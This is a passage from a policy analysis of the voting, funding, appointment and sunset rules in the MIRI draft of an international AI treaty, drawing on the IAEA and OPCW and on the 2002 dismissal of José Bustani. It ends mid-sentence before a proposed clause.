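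States can also gain influence less visibly, by lending staff and supplying intelligence. An expert on loan from a ministry who expects to return there will keep its interests in mind. An inspectorate with no satellites or agents of its own depends on others to tell it where to look. The MIRI draft accepts both kinds of dependence. American and Chinese officials would approve the larger training runs and audit high-risk workplaces, and the secretariat would rely mainly on the parties for intelligence. Scher and colleagues decided against giving the secretariat its own intelligence service, which they thought would be unprecedented on the scale required and unnecessary, since states would spy on each other anyway. They are probably right, but the United States and China would then have great influence over which suspected sites the council discussed.

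### What the founders could do under the MIRI draft

Article III requires consensus, so the governing council can act only if the United States and China agree, as long as they are its only members, and either country can block an action by the staff.

Suppose American satellites photograph what looks like an undeclared data centre in western China. The United States asks for a challenge inspection, which the council must approve by consensus. China votes no, so no inspection takes place. Even if a defector later brings documents that prove the site exists, the council cannot find China in breach unless China agrees. As the text is written, neither founder, China or the United States, could face a challenge inspection or be found in breach without its own consent.

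The general consensus rule applies to "proactive" decisions, a word the draft does not define. A lawyer might argue that a ruling on another state's complaint is reactive and therefore exempt from the rule. But the draft has no other voting rule that could apply to such a ruling, and it explicitly repeats the consensus requirement for challenge inspections.

The founders could also protect their allies from inspection. The United States, for example, could block the inspection of a suspected site in Japan. Brazil might have no such protector, and it would have 24 hours to open a suspected site once both founders agreed to an inspection. If Brazil accused China, China would help decide whether the accusation had merit.

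The founders would still face some scrutiny. Their declared data centres would be open to routine monitoring, and each founder would need the other's written approval for every training run in the monitored band. The gap concerns hidden sites, which are the reason for having challenge inspections. It also makes force more likely, because a founder that could not get a lawful inspection of its rival could still take protective action on its own evidence. The council would then review the attack, but the attacker could block any finding that it was unnecessary or disproportionate.

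Article XIV lets the council, which the founders control, amend the treaty alone. In a treaty with 150 parties, two governments could change the obligations of the other 148, and the article wouldn't stop them from exempting themselves from the training limits. The council must explain each proposal to the other parties but doesn't need their approval. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues write that major revisions "require substantial support from the parties", but the article doesn't contain that requirement. Drafters should treat the mismatch as an error and add the requirement.

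The IAEA's statute shows what such a rule could look like. Two-thirds of the members voting at its General Conference must approve an amendment, and two-thirds of all members must then accept it under their own constitutions. With 150 parties, 100 would have to accept. The amendment then binds every member, although a member that objects to it may leave. Under the MIRI agreement, a state would have to surrender or disable its large clusters before leaving.

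### Why the draft favours two states

Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as reflecting where power lies, since the treaty could not work without both countries. Other powerful states, such as the permanent members of the UN Security Council, would join only if the terms suited their security and economic interests, so the draft leaves further council seats to negotiation. Scher and colleagues expect that the two founders could attract nearly all other countries by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and could pressure the rest. They also value consensus because it makes the limits hard to relax when one government comes under short-term pressure.

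Consensus makes the limits equally hard to tighten when better algorithms require it. A founder whose companies benefited from a higher threshold could refuse to lower it. The director-general could lower it immediately for security reasons, but the change would last only thirty days unless the council approved it.

Aarne and Petrie make a better argument for vetoes when they discuss who should approve new rules for AI hardware. They compare requiring approval from each of certain major states with accepting any *k* of *n* votes. In the second system, a state can block a rule alone only if it holds more than *n* − *k* votes, so if a rule needed 67 votes out of 100, a state would need 34 to block it. A state with fewer would have to worry that others might combine to slow down a type of chip that it mainly uses, or to force it to share its technology. Major states would therefore bargain for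 enough votes to block rules alone, though Aarne and Petrie concede that some people may want a supermajority to be able to overrule a powerful state.

That argument justifies a veto over new rules, but it is a much weaker reason to let a state veto an inspection under rules it has already accepted. Hostile states could still demand inspections to harass or spy. A charter can deal with that through managed access and a cap on the number of inspections. The MIRI draft allows no more than 20 challenge inspections a year in any one party's territory.

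### How existing bodies count votes

Existing treaty bodies protect great powers to varying degrees. The table shows how many votes each body needs, assuming that every IAEA member votes.

| Body and decision | Members | Votes that adopt | Votes that block | Effect of an abstention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI draft's council, all decisions | 2 | 2 | 1 | Not stated |
| IAEA Board of Governors, most decisions | 35 | 18 | 18 | Fewer yes votes needed |
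| IAEA Board of Governors, budget total and choice of director-general | 35 | 24 | 12 | Fewer yes votes needed |
| Chemical weapons council, matters of substance | 41 | 28 | 14 | Same as a no |
| Chemical weapons council, stopping a challenge inspection | 41 | 31 | 11 | Helps the inspection go ahead |
| UN Security Council, matters of substance | 15 | 9, with no permanent member against | 1 permanent member, or any 7 members | Same as a no, but never a veto |

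No state has a veto on the IAEA's board. The *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* require two-thirds of the governors to be present. A tied vote fails, but governors who abstain count as not voting, so in theory a resolution could pass by one vote to none while everyone else in the room abstained.

Abstentions often decide how the board acts. In November 2024 Britain, France and Germany proposed a resolution criticising Iran. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called his counterparts in Brazil, South Africa, Bangladesh, Algeria, Burkina Faso and Pakistan, all board members, and urged them to stop it, according to the news channel Iran International. The resolution passed by 19 votes to 3, with China and Russia voting against it and 12 members abstaining. If the board had needed two-thirds of all its members, as the chemical weapons council does, the resolution would have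 fallen five votes short.

That council belongs to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* requires two-thirds of all 41 members for matters of substance, so a government can protect the accused by abstaining, without openly taking its side. According to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page, the council has generally worked by consensus. The numbers still matter because each side can use them to predict what will happen if the talks fail.

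In the Security Council, a vote against by China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States defeats a proposal, and it can end an inspectorate's mandate by blocking renewal. By long practice, an abstention by one of the five does not defeat a proposal, so a great power can tolerate a decision without endorsing it. The MIRI draft does not explain whether consensus means that both founders must vote yes or only that neither objects. It should allow either founder to abstain without blocking a decision.

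A great power that cannot block a finding may still block its consequences. The IAEA's board reports non-compliance to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. Even after a veto, the finding gives other governments an official reason to impose their own sanctions.

### Taking the vote away from the accused

The most direct remedy for the founders' immunity is to bar an accused state from voting on its own case. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. Members have rarely insisted on even that abstention.

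The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting a challenge inspection proceed unless three-quarters of the council's members vote to stop it. Neither the requesting state nor the suspected state may vote, so the suspected state needs 31 other governments to block the inspection. Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on this convention, but under their draft an inspection needs every founder's vote, so any one founder can block it.

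The convention's rule would not work in a council of two. If one founder accused the other, excluding both would leave nobody to vote, and excluding only the accused would make its accuser the sole judge. The council would need more members first, but if it kept the consensus rule, each new member could also block an inspection of itself. The drafters would therefore have to change the voting rule before adding seats.

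The United States and China may not accept an authority that neither controls. Both gave up the right to veto inspections when they joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but this is weak evidence that they would do the same for AI. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the convention, and chemical weapons matter much less to a great power's security than AI may. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably a closer comparison. It requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections but exempts the five states it recognises as nuclear powers.

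The founders would therefore probably refuse to let other states rule on whether they had broken the treaty. They might accept a narrower arrangement borrowed from bilateral arms control. New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty, let each side carry out up to 18 inspections a year without asking a council. The MIRI draft's annual limit of 20 challenge inspections could become a quota, with a share for each founder to use against the other without a vote. This would close the most dangerous gap and reduce each founder's sovereignty only slightly, since each would gain the same right it granted the other. The other parties would gain no such right and would have to persuade one founder to inspect the other on their behalf.

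### Seats for middle powers

Middle powers are states, such as the Netherlands (home of ASML), that are too weak to dictate the treaty but strong enough to matter to it. Under the MIRI draft, a middle power without a council seat may join the council's discussions and see sensitive information only if the founders select it, and even then it has no vote.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) contains a useful test for such arrangements. Drawing on the philosopher Philip Pettit, Rost asks whether the people affected by a decision can in practice challenge, review and override it. Under the draft, parties can challenge a decision by raising concerns and proposing amendments, but the council that made the decision also reviews it, and the parties can't override any decision.

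Two existing councils reserve seats for states with advanced industries and rotate the rest among other states. Under the IAEA's statute, the outgoing board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member in any region those ten leave out. In practice, the board designates 13 members, and the General Conference elects the other 22 by region for two-year terms. On the chemical weapons council, 16 of the 41 seats normally go to the states with the largest chemical industries in their regions. An AI authority could assign reserved seats by computing capacity or chip production.

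States that rotate through board seats would each have little influence. If the authority had 150 parties and the IAEA's mix of seats, 137 states would share 22 places, and each would serve a two-year term about once every twelve years. Small states might gain more from a right to be heard at any time. Under the IAEA's rules, any member can put an item on the provisional agenda, even if it does not sit on the board. The founders would give up almost nothing by granting this right, so they would have little reason to refuse it.

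Taiwan is harder to fit in because it is important in chipmaking but would not join as a party. Scher and colleagues suggest that it adhere informally, as it does to the nuclear regime, which would open its factories to inspection without giving it a vote. Allocating council seats by chip production would give Taiwan a seat, and China would object.

Drafters should settle the distribution of seats before the treaty opens, because states rarely agree to change it later. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, traces the arguments over the IAEA board from 1957 onwards and calls one round of talks, from 1979 to 1981, "Consultations Without End". In 1999 the IAEA's members approved an amendment to enlarge the board to 43 seats, but by 2025 too few had formally accepted it for it to take effect. The acceptance requirement protects members from unwanted amendments, but it has also kept the board's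 composition from changing.

### Requiring two majorities

Extra seats matter little if the founders can still pass rules alone. A double majority prevents this by requiring separate majorities in two groups. The Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects in poorer countries, uses one for formal votes in its council. A proposal needs support from 60% of the participating countries and from donors who supply 60% of the money.

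Suppose an AI authority's council had the two founders and 13 elected members, and a decision needed seven elected votes with neither founder against it. Either founder could block a proposal, as could any seven elected members, but the founders could no longer change the rules without support from elected members. The elected members also could not combine to outvote a founder, which is the danger that Aarne and Petrie describe.

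The founders might well accept this for amendments and for raising thresholds, since each would keep its veto and they would lose only the ability to impose joint decisions on everyone else. They would be more likely to resist it for urgent cuts to thresholds, because winning over seven more governments could take weeks. The charter could let the two founders lower a threshold immediately and require the elected members to confirm the change within a few months.

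Another possibility is to give states votes in proportion to what they pay, as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) does. According to *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025), a mathematical study of voting power, as few as nine of the 191 countries on the IMF's Board of Governors could pass a decision under the weights of March 2025, if they included the largest contributors. Weighted votes reassure states that pay a lot, but they would be a poor choice for an AI authority whose two founders paid for everything, because the founders would hold every vote.

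### Who pays, and what happens when they stop

Article III of the MIRI draft charges the regular budget only to council members and lets the council set their shares. This spares poorer parties the cost, but it lets either founder cut the authority's funding. A founder could block the budget, because the council adopts it by consensus, and the draft does not specify whether last year's budget continues if the founders disagree. A founder could also refuse to pay. If the founders split the cost in proportion to their UN dues, the United States would pay about 52% and China about 48%, so either could withhold roughly half the authority's income. It would keep its vote, because the draft has no penalty for late payment.

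The UN already faces this risk. In January 2026 its secretary-general, António Guterres, warned member states that the organization faced financial collapse. At the end of 2025, members owed a record of almost $1.6 billion in regular dues. The United States, whose share of the regular budget is 22%, had not paid its 2025 dues. The UN's financial rules worsened the shortfall by requiring it to credit unspent funds back to its members, even when some of the money had never arrived.

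Both the IAEA and the chemical weapons organization spread their costs among all members on a scale based on the UN's. On that scale, losing the American contribution would remove about 22% of the budget instead of half. A lower cap would reduce the exposure further, but other members would have to pay more. The United States and China together pay about 42% of the UN's regular budget. If a charter limited each to 10%, the other members' share would rise from 58% to 80%, and their average bill would go up by more than a third. Great powers have no reason to refuse a cap, since it saves them money. The United States itself pressed the UN to lower its ceiling from 25% to the present 22%, which it did in 2000. Resistance would come from middle powers, which would have to decide how much to pay for the authority's independence.

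A reserve fund would temporarily keep the authority running if a founder stopped paying. If dues follow the UN scale, a reserve of 22% of annual spending would replace one year of American contributions, and 42% would replace a year of contributions from both founders. The charter should let the secretariat keep this money instead of returning it, and should let last year's budget continue automatically when the council cannot agree on a new one. Multi-year funding would also help, but the US Congress usually appropriates money one year at a time and would probably refuse to bind future Congresses. It might be easier to ask each founder for a large deposit when it ratifies the treaty, while political support is at its highest.

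Voluntary contributions also need rules. The MIRI draft regulates only the regular budget, so a government could offer extra money for inspections it favours. The IAEA's statute puts voluntary contributions into a general fund, and the board needs the General Conference's approval for how it uses them. An AI charter could also ban contributions tied to a particular country or site.

The IAEA and the chemical weapons organization also take away a member's vote once it owes as much as its dues for the previous two years, unless the cause was beyond its control. A state that pays 22% of the budget could therefore withhold almost 44% of a year's budget before losing its vote. At the UN, the equivalent rule applies only in the General Assembly, so a permanent member of the Security Council can stop paying and keep its veto. An AI charter could suspend a founder's veto after one year of arrears,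 but Washington and Beijing would be more likely to reject this than any other financial remedy. Without it, a founder could cut its payments and still block the budget, amendments and any inspection of its own sites, while the secretariat ran on its reserve.

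## Appointing and protecting the head of the authority

A state that cannot win a vote or cut the budget can still try to replace the person who runs the authority. Under the MIRI draft, the director-general can tighten the training limits for thirty days on her own judgment, decide which activities are safe enough for an exemption, and create or abolish the secretariat's divisions. A government that dislikes how she uses these powers will look for a way to remove her, and one that wants a favour will use the approaching end of her term as leverage. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and a tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

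### The removal of José Bustani

The OPCW's member states appointed José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, as its first director-general in May 1997 for a four-year term. In May 2000, a year before that term ended, they renewed it by acclamation, with American support, until May 2005. In February 2001 US Secretary of State Colin Powell wrote to him praising the organization's accomplishments, and that May the US representative publicly thanked him for his "tireless work".

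In January 2002 American officials asked Brazil to recall Bustani, according to the letters collected in the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002). Brazil replied that it was satisfied with him and had no say in his future, since he worked for all the members. On 28 February the Americans asked Bustani himself to resign, and he refused. He later told *The New York Times* that John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, had given him 24 hours to leave (Common Dreams, 2013).

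In March 2002 the United States asked the OPCW's 41-member executive council to call for his resignation. The motion fell short of the required two-thirds of all council members. The United States then turned to the conference of all 145 member states, which a third of the members can summon to a special session. The conference needs only two-thirds of the members "present and voting", so abstentions do not count. On 22 April the conference dismissed him with immediate effect.

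| Vote in 2002 | For | Against | Abstaining | Under the council's rule | Under the conference's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Council, March | 17 | 5 | 18 | Failed: 28 of 41 needed | Would have passed: 17 of 22 votes cast |
| Conference, April | 48 | 7 | 43 | Would have failed: 97 of 145 needed | Passed: 48 of 55 votes cast |

If the two bodies had swapped voting rules, both results would have been reversed. Bustani had warned foreign ministers on 2 April that an abstention in the conference would help the motion. The motion would have failed with 25 votes against, so he needed only 18 of the 43 abstaining states to vote no. The abstaining states included Argentina, France and South Africa, according to the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002). The 48 governments that voted to remove him made up a third of the membership, which had reappointed him without objection.

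### The charges and the reply

In *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, the American representative, Donald Mahley (2002), accused Bustani of disdain for the council, arbitrary treatment of staff and failing to match spending to income. The organization had run a deficit in 2000, and the State Department said the organization was carrying out only 55% of the inspections planned for 2002. Washington also alleged that Bustani had threatened punitive inspections of industrial sites in five states that had complained to him. A US official told Brugger (2002), in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*, that the last straw was Bustani's attempt to remove his Australian deputy, John Gee.

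Bustani blamed the shortfall on budgets that were too small and dues that arrived late, including American dues. He pointed out that the organization's chief financial officers had all been Americans nominated by Washington, and that the auditors had found no impropriety. He also said that he could not have targeted anyone, because each inspection plan needed four signatures. Mahley conceded that the financial difficulties were "not solely" Bustani's making. But the auditors' finding does not prove that Bustani managed the organization well, and The Christian Science Monitor's *US diplomatic might irks nations* reported that several officials and delegates described him as secretive and abrasive.

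Bustani and the United States also disagreed about Iraq. Bustani had been encouraging Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have brought in OPCW inspectors while UN inspectors were shut out. He told Mother Jones (2002) that this could have opened the way to a peaceful settlement, and he suggested that the United States did not want one. Eric Terzuolo, the American representative in The Hague, called this a misrepresentation and said that the United States would welcome Iraq as a member, but not as a substitute for the UN's inspections. The American concern had some basis, because the convention allows managed access, whereas the Security Council had demanded unrestricted access to Iraq. It is also plausible that a government considering war did not want a rival inspection plan. It is unclear from the record how much each motive mattered.

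No neutral party examined any of this before the vote. Bustani offered to submit to an independent inquiry, but the United States declined. On the eve of the vote, Mahley read out a document, dated 5 April, in which Bustani supposedly offered to make an American his deputy if Washington dropped the special session. Bustani denied any knowledge of it in a statement the next day, and the conference voted that day without establishing who had written it. Delegates also knew that the organization might lose its largest contributor's money if he stayed.

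### Judgment 2232

Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from international organizations that accept its jurisdiction. The OPCW had accepted it in July 1997, in a letter from Bustani as director-general. The tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, dealt with the OPCW's objections before turning to the dismissal.

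The OPCW argued that Bustani had no right to bring his case to the tribunal. Its staff rules gave a right of appeal to "staff members", and since the director-general appoints and supervises them, the OPCW said he could not be one himself. The judges replied that the convention forbids the director-general, the inspectors and the other staff to take instructions from governments. He was therefore an international civil servant like them, with the same access to the tribunal. The OPCW also pointed out that in 1999 the UN's cultural agency, UNESCO, had added a clause to its head's contract that expressly gave the tribunal jurisdiction. The judges thought UNESCO had been sensible to remove a doubt, but they did not infer that heads without such a clause could not appeal to the tribunal.

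Staff normally had to go through an internal appeals council first. The judges excused Bustani from this step because he would have been appealing to a body set up under his own authority, and his successor would have made the final decision.

The OPCW's main objection was that the tribunal could not review the dismissal because it was a political act of the organisation's highest body. The tribunal held that ending one person's appointment early is an administrative decision even when the reasons are political. The rank of the body that made the decision did not matter, because the tribunal must be able to review any decision about an individual that may breach an employment contract.

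On the dismissal itself, the judges accepted that the members had called the special session properly and that the conference had broad powers over the organization. But the only reason in the resolution was "lack of confidence", which the judges called "extremely vague". The United States had made detailed charges in its own papers and speeches, but the judges could only assume that the majority agreed with them.

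The tribunal then set out the principle that matters most for a new charter, that a head's independence rests partly on a fixed term of office. If the appointing body could end that term at will, the head would be exposed to pressure and political change. The tribunal accepted that grave misconduct might exceptionally justify dismissal, but only after the accused had been able to mount an effective defence before an independent and impartial body, which Bustani had not.

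The tribunal set aside the decision and awarded him the salary he would have earned up to May 2005, less any termination payments, plus €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million in moral damages, which he intended to give to an OPCW programme for developing countries.

Bustani did not ask for his job back. Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina had replaced him as director-general on 25 July 2002, six days after Bustani filed his complaint. By the time of the judgment, Pfirter had been in office for almost a year, and the invasion of Iraq had begun nearly four months earlier. The OPCW, not the United States, owed him the money, although the United States had led the campaign to remove him. If the OPCW paid it from its regular budget, the United States covered 22%, and the other members, including those that had voted to keep him, covered the rest.

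### Whether the tribunal went too far

The convention gives the conference the power to appoint a director-general but does not mention dismissal. Bustani concluded that the conference could not dismiss one, while the OPCW argued that its general powers were enough. Shortly before the council voted, the organization's legal adviser prepared an opinion on the question (Murphy 2002, *U.S. Initiative to Oust OPCW Director-General*).

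The argument that the tribunal overreached starts from the OPCW's pleadings. In earlier judgments the tribunal had held that it has only the powers its statute gives it and that parties must expressly agree to its jurisdiction. It had also once refused to review a resolution adopted by the highest body of the International Telecommunication Union. Yet in Bustani's case it required an independent hearing, which the convention does not mention, before a body that did not exist. On this view, judges meant to settle disputes about pay and contracts had limited what 145 governments could do with their own organization.

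In *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT* (2004), Klabbers asks whether the judgment was constitutionalism "in disguise". By constitutionalism he means, roughly, placing limits on what an organization may do. He also cites the lawyer Paul Szasz's view that staff can occasionally challenge political decisions indirectly before such tribunals. *The Relevance of Bustani Judgment of the Administrative Tribunal of the ILO*, an article in a Brazilian law journal, welcomes the ruling as strengthening the autonomy of international organizations.

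The tribunal had a stronger argument for its jurisdiction than for the procedure it required. Without jurisdiction, Bustani would have had no court to hear his case, whereas the requirement of an independent hearing came from general principles that another panel might read differently. The judges were also more cautious than their critics might suggest, since they did not rule on his claim that the conference had misused its authority under American pressure. Drafters can avoid this debate by stating both the jurisdiction and the procedure in the charter.

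### Pressure on appointments, and the next job

A state can also put pressure on an agency by blocking the appointment of its head. In August 2020 the head of the World Trade Organization (WTO), Roberto Azevêdo, left a year early to join PepsiCo. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala had the broadest support among members to succeed him, but the Trump administration's trade representative blocked her. Washington dropped its opposition only after Joe Biden won the presidential election, and the post was vacant for about six months.

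What happened next shows how insecure deputies' jobs are. Shortly after taking office in March 2021, Okonjo-Iweala told the sitting deputies that she would not keep them. Two of them went to the same tribunal as Bustani, and in February 2026, almost five years after the notice, it ordered the WTO to pay each of them three months' salary, as Kanth (2026) reported in *ILO tribunal rules against WTO in ex-DDGs contract dispute*. A deputy whose job depends on the next head has reason to be careful about what he says while the post is vacant.

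An agency head may also want a better job. In November 2025 Argentina nominated Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director-general, to be the next UN secretary-general while he was still responsible for reporting on Iran's nuclear programme. The Security Council recommends the secretary-general, so any permanent member can veto a candidate. The permanent members were divided over Iran, and almost any strong conclusion might have lost him a vote. Governments that a finding went against could now attribute it to his ambition, and that suspicion damages an inspectorate even when it is false. None of this shows that he altered a report.

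### The recall clause in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues give the director-general a four-year term, renewable once, and let the governing council recall her. Their Article III does not list any grounds for recall or provide for notice or a hearing.

If recall counts as one of the "proactive" decisions that need consensus, the rule protects her from what happened to Bustani, because neither Washington nor Beijing could remove her alone. But the two founders could still remove her together. If both wanted to raise the training limit and she warned the other parties that the change was dangerous, the founders could dismiss her the same day without giving a reason, and the other parties would have no vote.

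Requiring consensus also makes it hard to remove a head who should be removed. If she were passing American secrets to China, China could block her removal. Once she left, the founders would have to agree on a successor, and the draft does not provide for an acting head. The WTO's six-month vacancy followed an objection from one government among more than 160. A council of two rivals could easily leave the post empty for longer.

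It is uncertain whether a court would uphold a dismissal under the MIRI draft's recall clause. In Judgment 2232, the ILO tribunal condemned a power of dismissal at the appointing body's "unfettered discretion", which describes the draft's recall power fairly well. But the treaty in that case, the Chemical Weapons Convention, did not mention dismissal, while the MIRI draft expressly allows recall, so a tribunal might decide that the director-general accepted the risk when she took the job. The draft also gives her no court in which to challenge a recall. The charter could provide one by accepting the ILO tribunal's jurisdiction over the authority's staff and naming the director-general among them.

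### A better removal clause, step by step

The charter should start with a rule from the Chemical Weapons Convention that Article III lacks. The director-general may not seek or receive instructions from any government, and member states must respect the international character of the job. In April 2002 Bustani wrote that Washington had disregarded the international character of his job by asking Brazil to recall him, and had violated the ban on instructions by telling him to resign. These provisions did not keep him in office, but the tribunal could base its ruling on them.

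The clause would then list the grounds for removal. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, allows states to remove the court's prosecutor for serious misconduct, a serious breach of duty or inability to do the job. An AI charter could copy these grounds and add persistent mismanagement that the external auditor has documented. Otherwise, governments that wanted to remove an incompetent head would be tempted to invent misconduct. The clause should also bar dismissal for a lawful decision, such as reporting a suspected breach, or for loss of confidence alone.

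Mahley argued in 2002 that no international organization can thrive if its members do not support its management. That is true, especially for an authority that would depend on governments to open their data centres. But members with good reason to withdraw their support should be able to say what the head did to lose it.

The accusing governments would send the director-general and every party their written charge and evidence, and she would have thirty days to reply. Bustani complained that members had to decide whether to call the special session before the United States had sent them its explanatory memoranda. Once the session opened, the conference had to seek consensus for only 24 hours before it voted (OPCW, 2002).

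Three judges would then have sixty days to hear both sides and establish the facts. The authority would draw them by lot from a list that the parties had approved in advance, excluding nationals of the accusing states and of the director-general's own country. If the judges found the charge unproven, the case would end. A panel like this could have asked the OPCW's auditors about the deficit in 2000 and traced the document of 5 April. For an AI authority, the judges would also need clearance to see secret evidence, because the most likely serious charge against its head is leaking it.

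If the judges found the charge proven, governments would still decide whether it justified removal. Requiring the support of two-thirds of all the parties could protect the head so strongly that removal became impossible. In 2002 only 98 of the OPCW's 145 members voted or abstained in the conference, so under that rule 97 of those 98 would have had to support dismissal. By contrast, 40 of the 41 council members took part in the council. The vote should therefore take place in an enlarged governing council of two founders and 13 elected members. Removal would need ten votes, so an abstention would count against it, and neither founder would have a veto.

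The founders might accept this more readily than losing their other vetoes, since each would still have to approve the head's appointment and could still block the secretariat's decisions. If they insisted on a council of two, the grounds for dismissal and the hearing would matter even more, because they would be the head's only protection against joint dismissal.

Sometimes the head would have to step aside during the inquiry, for instance if she might destroy evidence or intimidate witnesses. Governments could easily abuse a power to suspend her, because a few weeks would be enough to keep her out of the way during a disputed inspection. The charter should therefore require the same ten votes to suspend her, limit the suspension to the ninety days needed for her reply and the hearing, and return her to office automatically if the council had not removed her by then. She would keep full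 pay, so that nobody could force her to resign by cutting off her income. A deputy with a fixed term would exercise her powers, and neither she nor the accusing governments could replace the deputy during the suspension.

Finally, she could appeal to the tribunal, and the council could not appoint a successor until the tribunal ruled. Bustani waited almost fifteen months for his judgment and the WTO's deputies waited nearly five years, so the charter would have to set a much shorter deadline, perhaps sixty days. The tribunal could then reinstate a head who had been wrongly dismissed, which would make an unlawful dismissal much less worth attempting.

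### One long term or two short ones

A clause that makes the head hard to remove would give governments a reason to wait until the term ends and refuse reappointment. Klabbers observes that clashes between states and agency heads usually fade away or end with the head not being reappointed or the state leaving. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali, although the other 14 members of the Security Council supported him. The United States also left UNESCO for almost two decades because it disliked how Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow ran the agency. A state gives up much less by refusing reappointment than by leaving, and refusal requires no charge or hearing.

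Under the MIRI draft, either founder, the United States or China, could refuse to renew the director-general, so she would need the goodwill of both governments she was policing throughout her first four years. If an American company asked for an exemption to train a large medical model, she might lose Washington's vote by refusing or Beijing's by approving. Her safest course would be to delay every decision that either government might resent. Such delay would be dangerous because her emergency power exists for cases in which waiting is a risk.

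A single term of about seven years would remove the head's incentive to please governments to win a second term. The International Criminal Court's prosecutor serves up to nine years and cannot be re-elected. But a poor choice would last longer. Governments that expected this would probably take longer to agree on a candidate, and in the head's last year they might simply wait for a successor. Renewal also lets members keep someone good without another search, though it may not reflect real support. The OPCW later told the tribunal that some states had accepted Bustani's second term only because there was no other candidate.

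The single term is the better choice for an authority with two dominant members, provided that the removal clause works well enough to remove a bad appointee. If the founders insisted on four-year terms, the charter could give the director-general a second term automatically unless two-thirds of the council voted against her. Even in the council of two, both founders would then have to object to deny her a second term.

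Neither arrangement stops a head from seeking governments' support for her next post. The charter could bar her from standing for any other national or international office while she held the job and for two years afterwards, and pay her an allowance for those two years. Some able candidates would turn the job down on those terms, particularly career diplomats in their fifties. The bar on standing while in office matters more and burdens candidates less, so if drafters had to concede something in negotiations, they could drop the two-year wait.

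## Setting time limits on mandates and emergency powers

The director-general's term limits how long one person may use the authority's powers, but a charter can also limit how long the powers themselves last. It can do this with a sunset clause, which ends something on a set date unless somebody renews it. If the clause covers the whole treaty, the authority would close when the treaty expired. If it covers one power, such as the power to interview researchers, the authority would lose that power but keep the others. If it covers a single emergency decision, such as an order that lowers a training threshold overnight, the staff would only need permission to keep the order in force.

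### Who holds the veto

Under a consensus rule, the default determines whether one founder can end a power or keep it in force. By withholding consent, either founder can end a power that expires unless the governing council renews it, or preserve one that continues until the council revokes it.

Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, uses the legal scholar David Caron's term "reverse veto" for the ability to block the end of a measure. The Security Council's sanctions on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War had no end date, so the United States could stop the council from easing them for as long as it liked. A sunset clause removes the reverse veto, but it is rigid because the power ends on a set date however things have gone. Galbraith prefers a clause that names in advance who may end a measure, on what grounds and how quickly.

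Whether a restriction should expire or continue by default depends on which mistake would do more harm. Keeping a restriction after it is no longer needed costs money and limits liberty every year, while letting it lapse too early may allow a training run that the treaty exists to prevent.

### The time limits in the MIRI draft

Article XV gives the treaty unlimited duration. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short, and that leaders can always end a long halt early. But both the United States and China would have to agree to end it, so either could prolong the restrictions on every other party.

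The main safeguard against drift is a review conference every three years, to which the council must invite all parties. The conference may assess how the treaty is working, but Article XIV gives it no power to change anything. The compute-cap treaty drafted by Miotti and Wasil has its parties meet at least once a year to review the training threshold. Three years is a long interval in this field. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given capability would fall to a twenty-seventh of its starting level between conferences. Scher and colleagues accept that the interval may need to be shorter.

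The secretariat can act much faster. The director-general can make emergency changes to the training thresholds, the size of cluster that owners must declare and the boundaries of banned research. These changes lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them. The secretariat's power to pause training runs has no time limit, although a pause on a whole class of runs could affect as many developers as a new threshold.

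### Stopping an emergency order from becoming permanent

Suppose the secretariat learns of a training method that needs less compute, and on 1 March the director-general cuts the monitoring threshold from 10^22 to 10^21 FLOP. A Brazilian hospital group had planned a training run of 5 × 10^21 FLOP for a model that reads X-rays. The run needed no permission in February, but it now falls in the monitored band, so American and Chinese inspectors must approve it. China thinks the cut is excessive and withholds its approval in the council, so the order lapses on 31 March, but the director-general reissues it the same morning.

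Nothing in Article III stops her from issuing twelve orders in a row, which would cover 360 days without the council ever approving the rule. Even if she sincerely believed in the danger, she would have taken over a decision that the draft reserves to the council.

China might have a remedy, because every council member can veto the secretariat's decisions. But the emergency clause provides that changes "remain in effect for thirty days" and mentions the veto only for the period after that, so the director-general could argue that her orders cannot be vetoed until they lapse. If she is right, she can reissue them indefinitely. Otherwise, a founder can cancel an emergency order within the hour, which makes the power useless whenever a founder objects.

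The same problem has arisen under national constitutions. Brazil's 1988 constitution let the president issue provisional measures that lapsed after thirty days unless Congress passed them. Presidents reissued them month after month, in some cases for years. A 2001 constitutional amendment lengthened the period to sixty days, allowed one extension, and banned reissuing a lapsed or rejected measure in the same legislative session. In Italy, where decree-laws lapse after sixty days, the Constitutional Court ruled in 1996 that the government could not reissue them without new grounds of urgency.

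Another gap in the emergency clause is that it lets the director-general loosen the limits as well as tighten them. She might raise the prohibited threshold for a month so that parties could build defences against a state outside the treaty. At full speed, a site with 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, and the model would still exist after the order lapsed.

A clause to close these gaps could read:

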